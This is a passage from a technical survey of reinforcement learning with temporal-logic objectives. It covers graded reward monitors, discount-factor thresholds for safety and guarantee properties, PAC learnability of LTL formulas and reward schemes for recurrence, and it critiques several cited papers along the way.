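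This depends on the product being finite. For example, a robot might choose a level of care n = 1, 2, 3, … before each round of work and break down permanently in that round with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it starts at level 5 and goes up by one each round, it works forever with probability at least 15/16. Under a policy that depends only on the current state, the robot has the same positive chance of breaking down in every round, so it eventually breaks down with probability 1. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) classifies how much memory such infinite problems require and finds that, for the limit superior, random choices can sometimes replace a step counter.

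### Graded signals

The same four aggregations also apply when the signal takes values between 0 and 1. For example, a letter might record that the robot's answer had quality 0.5, rather than only that the robot answered. Chatterjee and colleagues call a function that assigns a number to every trace a *quantitative language*, and define such functions by automata with a number on each transition. When the values are only 0 and 1, limit superior gives the automata that accept if a run visits a set infinitely often, and limit inferior gives those that accept if it eventually stays in one. Minimum, maximum and 1 − z replace "and", "or" and "not". Negation still exchanges the classes, since 1 − lim sup b is the limit inferior of 1 − b.

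The monitor also works with numbers in place of its bits. For example, the rule for p S q becomes max(q, min(p, stored value)), and the weak operator wS uses the same rule with a different starting value. Suppose a request comes in, the robot gives an answer of quality 0.5, nothing happens for a step, and then the robot gives a full answer. The signal for (¬r) wS a is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. If the letters use only finitely many grades, so do the stored values, and the product remains finite.

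Each threshold in the graded problem gives an ordinary recurrence property, such as "the grade is at least 0.6 infinitely often". But different thresholds can favour different policies, so solving for each threshold separately may not solve the graded problem. Suppose the best grade that recurs on the ward is 0.6, while the storeroom always has grade 1 and getting stuck has grade 0. Staying is best for the threshold 0.6, and leaving is best for the threshold 1. The expected limit superior is 0.6 for staying and 0.7 for leaving, so leaving is better overall.

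Chatterjee and Henzinger solve this in polynomial time. Their algorithm starts with the highest grade and marks all states from which some policy can obtain it infinitely often with probability 1. It removes these states and the actions that might lead to them, then repeats with the next grade down. Every marked state then gets an extra action, which is to stop and collect the state's grade. The best expected limit superior equals the best expected grade collected in this new problem, and one linear program computes it. For the limit inferior, they mark, for each grade, the states from which a policy can eventually keep the signal at or above that grade.

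With graded rewards, the choice of aggregation can visibly change behavior. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander on the same rewards with five different aggregations. With the minimum, it descended cautiously. With a discounted maximum, it fired its engines hard and risked crashing. With the discounted sum minus the variance, it stayed in the air until the attempt ended, because landing and crashing both bring extreme rewards.

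### A running maximum needs a register

When the signal is always 0 or 1, the guarantee equation doesn't need to track the past, because no later value can improve on the first 1. When the signal is graded, a run that has already reached 0.6 benefits only from later values above 0.6, so the best decision can depend on the maximum so far.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which a first reward of 6 is followed by a choice between a risky and a safe option. The risky option yields 12 or 0 and the safe one 9 or 7, each with equal probability. After the 6, the expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the risky option and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the safe one. Without the earlier 6, it is 6 for the risky option and 8 for the safe one, so the safe option is better.

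Suppose the agent reaches this choice with a previous reward of 6 half the time and 0 the other half. Always taking the risk is then worth 7.5, and always playing safe is worth 8. An agent that remembers the earlier reward takes the risk only after a 6, and this policy is worth 8.5.

The remedy is to store the running maximum in a register m, which becomes part of the state. Let V(x, m) be the best expected final maximum when the agent arrives in x with m in the register, and let g(x) be the grade in x. With m′ = max(m, g(x)),

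V(x, m) = max over c of Σ_y P(x, c, y) V(y, m′).

Like the guarantee equation, this equation can have several solutions, and the right one is the least with V(x, m) ≥ m′. Veviurko and colleagues add discounting, which makes the solution of their equation unique. Because later rewards count for less, the method divides the register by γ at each step, so a new reward must exceed the old maximum rescaled to the current step.

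Without the register, the recursion takes the maximum of the current reward and the expected future value. In a random environment this can underestimate the expected maximum, as in the example, giving the risky option a value of 6 instead of 9. Veviurko and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. The version with a register learned to reach the goal, while the results without it were very inconsistent.

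A running minimum needs a register for the same reason, but the two limits don't, because no finite part of the past affects them. In this respect, grading makes safety and guarantee harder to optimise than recurrence and persistence.

### Experiments with quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, automatically generate monitors with registers and use them to train agents in 12 simulated environments. They write their formulas with future-time operators and interpret them over finite episodes. The monitor for F p outputs the largest value of p so far, and the one for G p outputs the smallest. A designer weights each formula, and the agent receives the weighted sum at every step. If any safety formula fails, the agent instead receives a fixed reward of at most 0 for the rest of the episode, so success on other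 formulas cannot make up for the failure, as with an infimum.

In the Cartpole environment, where a cart must balance a pole, one formula is G *balanced* with weight 4. The value of *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The other is FG *reach_goal* with weight 2, where *reach_goal* measures how far the cart has come towards its goal.

On a finite episode, GF p and FG p both depend only on the last value of p, so for either formula the monitor outputs the signal's current value. An alternating signal therefore produces the same rewards under both formulas, although on an infinite run it satisfies GF p and violates FG p.

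The construction also has a gap, because its product leaves out the monitor's registers, on which the reward depends. With the pole now upright, G *balanced* gives a reward of 3.6 if the lowest value so far was 0.9 and 0.8 if it was 0.2. The paper defines the product from only the environment state and the monitor's control state, yet states that a policy on this product is enough for an optimum. The product has to include the registers for its rewards to be Markovian.

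Adalat and Belardinelli compared their graded monitors with Boolean ones and with hand-written rewards. The next table gives average task completion, in per cent, over all training episodes, so the figures reflect both how fast an agent learned and how good it became.

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
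| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor did better than the Boolean one in 11 environments. Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's statement that the graded monitor "consistently matches or outperforms" the Boolean one. Hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitor in nine environments and performed about the same in Frozen Lake.

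Most of the graded monitors' advantage over Boolean ones comes from two environments, Acrobot and Pendulum. Graded monitors average 54.8 over all 12 environments and Boolean monitors average 43.1, but without those two the averages are 49.1 and 46.7. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing up to a target height. The gap there is 90 points, but it doesn't measure the effect of grading alone because the two monitors also had different tasks. The Boolean monitor rewarded reaching the height with weight 10, while the graded monitor used weight 50 and added a reward for upward speed with weight 10.

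## Discounted sums for safety and guarantee properties

Most learning programs maximise an expected discounted sum of rewards, rather than an expected infimum or supremum. When the reward is the signal b₀, b₁, b₂, … of a past formula, multiplying the sum by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1 without changing which policy is best:

D(b) = (1 − γ)(b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + …).

The score D(b) is also the probability that the signal is 1 at the last step of a run, if each step is the last one with probability 1 − γ. This is because the last step is then step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average.

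### Raw and latched signals

Suppose the ward robot must always obey some rule, and p means that it obeys the rule at the current step. G p and G(H p) express the same requirement, but their signals have different sums. Here are two policies with γ = 0.99:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Score with p | Score with H p |
|---|---|---|---|
| X breaks the rule once, at step 1. | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
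| Y obeys forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise breaks the rule at every step from step 1 on. | 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.901 |

With the raw signal p, policy X loses only the weight of step 1, which is 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.0099. With the latched signal H p, which stays at 0 after the first miss, X receives only the weight of step 0. Policy Y scores 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.901 with either signal. A learner that maximizes the discounted sum of the raw signal therefore chooses X, even though X always violates the requirement.

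A higher discount factor doesn't help. The raw scores are 1 − γ + γ² for X and 1 − 0.1γ for Y, so X scores higher whenever γ is above 0.9. With the latched signal, Y scores higher at every γ.

Guarantee properties have the same problem. Suppose one robot is certain to visit its goal at step 1 but leaves at once, while another has a 10% chance of arriving at step 1 and staying forever. With the raw signal g, their scores are 0.0099 and 0.099. With O g, they are 0.99 and 0.099, which correctly ranks the first robot higher.

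If the first visit to the goal comes at step τ, the score with O g is γ^τ. A single unscaled reward of 1 at the first visit gives the same score, so the once-only reward of Thiébaux and colleagues is equivalent to rewarding O g.

### Slow successes and late failures

Latching makes the score depend only on the step τ at which the signal changes, with γ^τ = 0 if it never does. For a guarantee property the score is γ^τ, and for a safety property it is 1 − γ^τ. The score still depends on when the change happens, although the requirement does not. With γ = 0.99, this can put the worse policy first:

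| Requirement | Policy | Satisfaction probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | Certain to arrive at step 100 | 1 | 0.366 |
| Reach the goal | Arrives at step 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise never | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| Never break the rule | Certain to break it at step 500 | 0 | 0.993 |
| Never break the rule | Breaks it at step 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise never | 0.9 | 0.901 |

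The first pair is in the right order only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.6γ, which requires γ > 0.6^(1/99), about 0.9949. The second pair requires γ⁵⁰⁰ > 0.1γ, so γ must be above about 0.9954. Discounting makes a learner favour early success and late failure. These are the same effect, because maximising the score for H p is the same as minimising the score for O ¬p.

The required discount factor rises with the delay and as the two policies' probabilities of reaching the goal get closer. If the quick option reaches the goal with probability 0.99 instead of 0.6, the certain arrival at step 100 has the higher discounted value only when γ is above about 0.9999.

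If the environment and the policies are deterministic, a latched signal ranks policies that reach the goal above those that never do, for any γ between 0 and 1. Reaching the goal gives a positive score, however late it happens, while a policy that never reaches it scores 0.

If some policy obeys the safety rule forever with probability 1, it scores 1, and any policy with a positive chance of breaking the rule scores less. This is true for every γ, even with the raw signal, but it only helps a learner that finds the exact maximum. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to break the rule at step 459 scores within 0.01 of a perfectly safe one.

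### Why some discount factor is high enough

**For a latched signal in a fixed finite MDP, there is a discount factor γ₀ < 1 such that, whenever γ₀ ≤ γ < 1, maximising the discounted sum also maximises the satisfaction probability.** The MDP is the product of the environment and the monitor. For every γ, at least one policy that always chooses the same action in the same product state maximises the discounted sum among all policies. We therefore only need to consider policies of this kind, and there are finitely many of them.

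Let V(π) be the expected score of policy π, and Pr(π) the probability that a run of π satisfies the property. As γ rises towards 1, γ^τ rises towards 1 on every run where the signal changes and stays at 0 on every other run. V(π) therefore rises towards Pr(π) for a guarantee property and falls towards it for a safety property.

If all these policies have the same satisfaction probability, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let v be the highest satisfaction probability among them, and let d > 0 be the gap between v and the next highest value.

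- **Guarantee.** Take a policy with satisfaction probability v. From some γ₀ on, its score is above v − d. A worse policy never scores more than its own satisfaction probability, which is at most v − d.
- **Safety.** A policy with satisfaction probability v scores at least v at every γ. The score of each worse policy falls towards a value of at most v − d. Since there are finitely many of them, all their scores are below v from some γ₀ on.

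*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves a more general theorem for any rewards in a finite MDP. When the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, every policy with the best discounted sum also has the best long-run average. For a latched signal, that average is the truth value of the requirement. The proof uses the fact that a policy's discounted sum is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross only finitely many times, so the order of the policies no longer changes after the last crossing.

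They also correct the common mistake of treating a discount factor as large enough once one particular good policy is optimal there and at every larger factor. In their example, three actions are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is optimal for every γ ≥ 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 the third is also worth 1, so a program that solves the problem at 3/4 may return the wrong action.

Below γ₀, the order can change many times. For any increasing list of discount factors, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an MDP in which the best policy alternates between two policies from one interval between factors to the next. This can also happen with latched signals. Take a polynomial that changes sign at the chosen factors, multiply it by γ and scale its coefficients down. Let the positive coefficients be the probabilities that one policy first reaches the goal at the corresponding steps, and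 let the absolute values of the negative coefficients be those probabilities for the other policy. The difference between the two scores is then this polynomial. A policy that scores higher at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 may therefore score lower at 0.999.

### How the threshold depends on the environment

Suppose the robot has one open request and two ways to answer it. A careful attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. A hasty attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the robot for good. Repeating the careful attempt answers the request with probability 1 and has the score

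pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ).

The hasty attempt scores 0.6γ, so the careful policy wins only if 1 − γ is less than 2p/(3(1 − p)).

| Chance p that a careful attempt succeeds | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.926 |
| 0.01 | 0.9933 |
| 0.001 | 0.99933 |

The states, actions and facts are the same in all three rows. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no single γ works for every p, and a learner usually doesn't know p in advance.

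Letting the reward depend on the history doesn't solve this problem. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no history-dependent reward with a fixed discount factor, if both are chosen without knowing the transition probabilities, always favours the policy most likely to reach a goal.

Their proof uses an environment with two options. The first leads to the goal at once with probability p₁. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves on to the goal with probability 1 − p₃ at each step. If p₁ = p₃ = 1, only the first option reaches the goal, so it must earn more by some margin ε. Because of discounting, everything after some step t can contribute at most ε/2. Now let p₁ and p₃ both be slightly less than 1. The second option then reaches the goal with probability 1, but almost always after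 step t, so the first option still earns more even though it is less likely to reach the goal. Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

The threshold for γ can be very close to 1 even when none of the probabilities is extreme. Suppose the careful method needs 20 successes in a row, each with probability 1/2, and starts again after every failure. It takes about two million steps on average, and it beats the hasty attempt only if γ is above about 0.9999997. Requiring one more success roughly halves the largest permitted value of 1 − γ.

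A designer can use the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator for the transition probabilities to compute a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. For an MDP with four states, probabilities in whole percentages and rewards of 0 or 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula sets 1 − γ to about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A formula in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gives about 10⁻¹⁸ for the same MDP.

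Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improve the bounds again in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, but the bounds can only be improved so much. They report that earlier authors found problems with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be of order 2^(n/3). They also note that no bound exists without a restriction on the probabilities, as in the careful robot example, where p can be arbitrarily small.

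A high discount factor γ also increases the number of samples needed in unknown environments. Gaubert and colleagues cite methods whose sample requirements grow roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9949 multiplies the requirement by about 7.5, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999997 multiplies it by more than 10¹³.

### Which properties a learner can master in a known number of steps

A learner could also estimate the satisfaction probability without discounting. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask what any learner could guarantee. Their learner observes N transitions of an unknown environment and may choose the state and action from which to observe each one. It then outputs a policy, which may depend on the history.

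They use the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) standard. For any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy must have a satisfaction probability within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. A formula is *learnable* if a single algorithm achieves this in every environment.

They prove that **an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary**, which means that for some fixed H, the first H letters of a trace always determine whether the trace satisfies it. An example is a ∧ X a, which requires a to hold at the first two steps. The finitary formulas are exactly those that express a property that is both a safety and a guarantee property. Neither F a nor G a is finitary, so neither is learnable.

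The impossibility proof uses two environments, each with three states: a start g, a good state h and a bad state q. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The requirement is F h. In each environment, always taking the action that can lead to h satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

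Every policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because the agent leaves g at the same rate in both and the action that takes it to h in one takes it to q in the other. Therefore, no policy can come within ε < 1/2 of the best satisfaction probability in both environments.

Until the learner has seen a transition out of g, its observations are the same in both environments. In at least one of them, it then fails with probability at least 1/2. The chance that N observations include no such transition is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. So half of this must be at most δ, which for δ < 1/2 gives

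N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this bound is 16 observations if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, while ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions stay the same. So the learner would fail even if N grew faster than any polynomial. The same two environments also rule out such a learner for the safety requirement G ¬q, because with probability 1 a run avoids q exactly when it reaches h.

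To extend this to every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a trace that ends in a finite word repeated forever, where switching to some other fixed continuation after any number of repetitions would change whether the trace satisfies the formula. For G a, this could be the trace {a}, {a}, {a}, …, since switching to ∅ forever at any time violates the formula. They then label the states of the two environments with letters so that staying in g repeats the word and leaving g determines whether the formula is satisfied.

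Such a trace must exist if the formula is not a guarantee property. Otherwise, a deterministic automaton for the formula that entered a cycle leading to acceptance could never reach one leading to rejection. Every satisfying trace would then have a prefix whose extensions all satisfy the formula, which would make the formula a guarantee property. The same argument, with acceptance and rejection exchanged, applies to formulas outside the safety class. A formula that is not finitary lies outside at least one of the two classes.

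For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues run an automaton alongside the environment and give a reward of 1 when it accepts. Since the first H steps determine whether the formula holds, this is a learning problem with episodes of fixed length H, for which an algorithm with a PAC guarantee already existed.

The limit on the number of steps keeps the effects of small errors about the environment small. A failure probability of one in a million per step lowers the chance of 100 safe steps to 0.9999, but the chance of being safe forever to 0. To choose well over an endless run, the learner would have to distinguish a failure probability of zero from a very small one, and no fixed number of observations is enough for that.

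Alur and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a lack of *robustness*. Suppose the robot can either wait, which is safe, or take an action that is certain to break the rule. If the probabilities change by a tiny δ, waiting breaks the rule with probability δ at each step, and the other action leads to permanent safety with probability δ. Waiting forever is now certain to break the rule eventually, so the other action is best, though it was the worst choice in the original environment.

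Discounted sums are robust, in that a small error in the probabilities reduces the sum a learner obtains only slightly, and this is why PAC algorithms exist for them. But such an algorithm guarantees only a nearly optimal sum. Alur and colleagues prove that, without knowledge of the probabilities, no step-by-step conversion of safety into discounted rewards can ensure that a nearly optimal sum always means a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. They also prove independently that no PAC algorithm covers all safety properties. The theorem of Yang and colleagues is stronger, because it shows that no PAC algorithm exists for any single formula that is not finitary.

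Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing combinations of a reward scheme and a learning method. One test used the requirement F h in the three-state environment, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. They measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For each p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. Results were similar in a grid of cells with a goal.

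The paper describes the growth in samples as exponential. Its lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, but each p was a fixed fraction of the one before, so such growth would also multiply the number of samples by a constant each time. The experiment illustrates, for particular programs, a theorem that the paper proves for all programs.

### Learning that is right from some unknown point on

PAC learning becomes possible if the learner is given a positive lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. The 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* uses this for guarantee properties, expressed as reaching a set of target states. Its algorithm isn't given the bound, so it starts with a guess and keeps lowering it.

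The algorithm works in stages k = 1, 2, 3, … In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ. It simulates the environment often enough that, if the assumption is true, the policy it outputs is within 2⁻ᵏ of the best, except with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The proof that it eventually succeeds has three steps:

1. The assumption is true from some stage on, because the smallest non-zero probability is a fixed positive number.
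2. The algorithm outputs only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so a positive gap separates the best from the next best. Once 2⁻ᵏ is smaller than this gap, a policy within 2⁻ᵏ of the best must itself be optimal.
3. The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

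So **with probability 1, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some finite stage on**. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because a PAC guarantee requires a number of observations, computable before learning starts, that suffices in every environment. In the 2026 result, the last stage with a non-optimal policy depends on the environment and on chance, and the learner cannot tell whether that stage has passed. In the example with g, h and q, the learner eventually sees a transition out of g, but no one can say how long this will take without knowing p.

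The 2026 paper slightly overstates its result when it says that knowing the gap and the smallest probability would let one predict the exact stage after which only optimal policies appear. Let K be the first stage at which the assumption holds and 2⁻ᵏ is below the gap. Any stage from K on can still fail with a small probability, and the proof bounds the chance that at least one does by 2^(1−K), which is not 0. K can also be large. With four states, two actions and probabilities in whole per cent, the paper's lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻³⁹, which would correspond to stage 131.

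The result also applies to safety. The robot can satisfy a safety requirement by reaching a region where it can avoid misses forever. The possible transitions alone determine which states belong to this region.

An earlier method, from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), translates temporal requirements into average rewards and then solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. Every finite MDP has a threshold above which a discount factor is high enough, so all but finitely many discount factors in the series exceed it, although the learner never knows its value. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, this method guarantees that the satisfaction probabilities approach the best value, but not that the policies ever become exactly optimal.

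The 2026 paper tests a modified version of its algorithm on nine standard problems, with ten trials each. The quality of the learned policy typically settled at stage 2. This is uninformative for Zeroconf, where the best probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal. In Dining Philosophers, the algorithm had found an optimal policy by stage 2 but could not confirm this for many more stages, because its upper and lower bounds on the best probability began to converge only around stage 16.

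## Average and discounted rewards for recurrence and persistence properties

The discounted sum of a latched signal ranks policies by their satisfaction probability once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. No latched signal exists for a property such as GF a. For a signal that keeps changing, the discounted sum scaled by 1 − γ approaches the signal's long-run average as γ rises towards 1. This average measures how often a holds, whereas GF a requires only that a hold infinitely often.

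### Frequent hits and endless hits

A trace can satisfy GF p with an average reward of 0, as in the earlier example where p holds only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

A stationary policy in a finite product produces such traces only with probability 0, because any state that it visits infinitely often comes round at a steady rate. Under such a policy, a run's average is positive exactly when the run has infinitely many hits, again with probability 1. The trouble starts when a learner compares expected averages, which mix the frequency of hits with the probability that they go on forever. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies of this kind:

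| Policy | Probability of GF p | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| A hit at every tenth step | 1 | 0.1 |
| A hit at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise no hits at all | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They also give a small grid world in which one action guarantees the requirement and another is a gamble that succeeds with probability p. Success brings more frequent hits, so the gamble has the higher average reward whenever p is above 1/2. This refutes the 2014 claim by Sadigh and others that rewarding hits with a high enough discount factor yields a policy that satisfies the requirement with probability 1 if one exists.

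Persistence has the same problem. On the busy ward with an exit to a storeroom, a robot that stays and always tries to answer has an average reward of about 0.976, but it keeps missing forever, so it satisfies FG p with probability 0. A robot that leaves for the storeroom has an average reward of only 0.7, but it satisfies FG p with probability 0.7.

The average also depends on which past formula the designer happens to choose. GF p and GF(p ∨ Y p) express the same property, but they rank these two signals in opposite orders:

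| Signal of p | Average of p | Average of p ∨ Y p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0, repeated | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, repeated | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both signals satisfy the property, so they should earn the same average reward. Suppose one policy produces the first signal with probability 0.8 and no hits otherwise, while another always produces the second. The second policy is better because it always satisfies the property. With p as the reward, the expected averages are 0.4 and 0.6, which ranks the policies correctly. With p ∨ Y p, they are 0.8 and 0.7, so the learner picks the worse policy.

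### Why no threshold on a discounted sum defines recurrence

Discounting limits how much late steps can add to a trace's score, even with a more elaborate reward. Let the reward r_t at each step lie between 0 and 1 and depend in any way on the prefix up to t, and let the score of a trace be (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). After n steps, the rest of the trace can add at most γⁿ, which is about 0.00004 when γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000.

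Suppose a trace scores c + d for some d > 0. When n is large enough that γⁿ < d, the first n rewards alone contribute more than c, so every continuation of that prefix also scores more than c. The traces that score more than c therefore form a guarantee property. By the same argument, the traces that score less than c also form a guarantee property, so the traces that score at least c form a safety property. Neither GF a nor FG a is a safety or guarantee property, so no choice of rewards, discount factor and threshold can define either of them.

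With the plain signal, a trace with a thousand hits followed by none scores 0.99996, although it violates GF p. A trace with a thousand misses followed by endless hits satisfies GF p but scores only 0.00004.

This argument applies to single traces with a constant discount factor. The known fixes either change the discounting or replace the sum with an average and let the reward depend on the environment's structure.

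### Stopping at random after a hit

Hahn and colleagues add one new state to the product, which the run never leaves once it enters. At every hit, the run moves to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where 0 < ζ < 1, and otherwise continues as before. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the new state, which turns recurrence into a guarantee property.

A run with N hits stops at some point with probability 1 − ζᴺ. If there are infinitely many hits, this probability is 1, however far apart the hits are. Steps without hits do not change it, so any outcome is still possible after a long prefix of misses. The policy with a hit at every tenth step now scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, for every ζ.

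The remaining error comes from hits on runs that have only finitely many. Since 1 − ζᵏ is at most k(1 − ζ), a policy's stopping probability lies between its satisfaction probability v and v + (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of hits before the run settles into the states it keeps visiting. For a stationary policy in a finite product, f is finite.

A high enough ζ therefore exists because there are only finitely many policies to compare, as with γ for latched signals. Once (1 − ζ)f is smaller for every policy than the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities, no worse policy can score as high as the best one. For example, suppose one robot always breaks down after 20 hits and another works forever with probability 0.6. The first scores 0.88 and ranks higher when ζ = 0.9, but it scores 0.18 and ranks lower when ζ = 0.99.

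If some policy satisfies the property with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because a policy that can end up with finitely many hits always scores less than 1. In practice the gap from 1 may be too small to detect. With ζ = 0.5, it is about one in a million after 20 stray hits.

Hahn and colleagues saw this in a test with two chains of states. The first has a hit at every step but leads to states without hits. The second has no hits along the way but leads to states where hits recur. They used Q-learning, which keeps one estimate for each state and action, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps for each value of ζ. At low values, the learner rated the two chains equally and chose between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At higher values, it chose the second chain and the probability jumped to 1.

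In tests on 21 models, the learned probabilities agreed with those that a separate program computed from the full model. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in 19 of these models, so the tests give little evidence about how hard it is to choose ζ when no policy is certain to succeed.

Even correct values don't always identify a good policy. If one action leads to a hit and then back to the same state, and another waits in that state, both have value 1, because waiting postpones the hit without making it less likely. Hahn and colleagues have the policy choose at random among all the best actions, so it cannot wait forever.

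A more practical drawback is that the reward comes late. With a hit every ten steps, the run needs about 1,000 steps on average to reach the rewarding state when ζ = 0.99, and about 100,000 when ζ = 0.9999. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) address this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* with an earlier reward, and show that the result is equivalent to a discounted sum with what they call a biased discount.

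One can see how such a sum arises by replacing the random stop with its expected value. The learner receives 1 − ζ at every hit, and each hit multiplies all later rewards by ζ. N hits then earn

(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᴺ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᴺ,

which is exactly the stopping probability.

### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a sum of this kind but also discounts the misses slightly. A hit earns 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by the discount factor β, while a miss earns nothing and multiplies them by a separate discount factor γ.

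The factor γ must be below 1 because the undiscounted equations, like those for guarantee properties, have several solutions, and a learner could get stuck at a wrong one. With both factors below 1, the solution is unique and Q-learning converges to it.

Suppose that m misses separate each hit from the next, and let V be the score counted from a hit. After the hit and the m misses, the situation is the same as before, so

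V = 1 − β + βγᵐV, which gives V = (1 − β)/(1 − βγᵐ).

Since γᵐ is at least 1 − m(1 − γ), the denominator is at most (1 − β) + m(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − β gives

V ≥ 1 / (1 + m(1 − γ)/(1 − β)).

So V approaches 1 if (1 − γ)/(1 − β) approaches 0, that is, if γ approaches 1 much faster than β does. For example, γ = 1 − (1 − β)² works. The bound still holds if the number of misses is random with mean m, because γ raised to that number has expected value at least γᵐ.

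A run with only N hits scores at most 1 − βᴺ, which tends to 0 as β tends to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues combine the two bounds to prove that **the expected score of every stationary policy tends to its probability of satisfying GF p**. So here too, when β is above some threshold, the policy with the best expected score also has the highest probability of satisfying GF p.

In their experiments β is 0.99 and γ is 0.99999. For a hit every ten steps, m is 9 and

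V = 0.01/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99999⁹) ≈ 0.991.

The next table compares this with the ordinary discounted sum, where both factors are 0.99.

| Steps from one hit to the next | Both factors 0.99 | Factors 0.99 and 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.504 |

The last row shows a limit of these particular factors. If the hits are 1,100 steps apart, a policy that is certain to keep hitting scores 0.48, which is lower than the score of one that hits at every step with probability 0.5. The designer has to choose β based on the number of stray hits and then γ based on the gaps between hits, but that number and those gaps depend on the unknown environment.

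Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds where a robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. The first task, a persistence property, is to end up permanently in one of two safe areas without ever entering an unsafe cell. The shortest route carries a 20% risk of entering one, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a detour that satisfies the property with probability 1. In the second task, a recurrence property, the robot has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and tell an adult if the baby wakes up. The product has 940 states, and the robot learned the task while avoiding the danger zone.

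### Average rewards that depend on the environment's structure

Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, return to average reward and change the reward function instead. They first show that a reward function that depends only on environment states and actions cannot work. For example, a car at home can stay there or drive to a petrol station and back, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car staying at home forever, so its average reward equals the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves gets the same average but fails the task.

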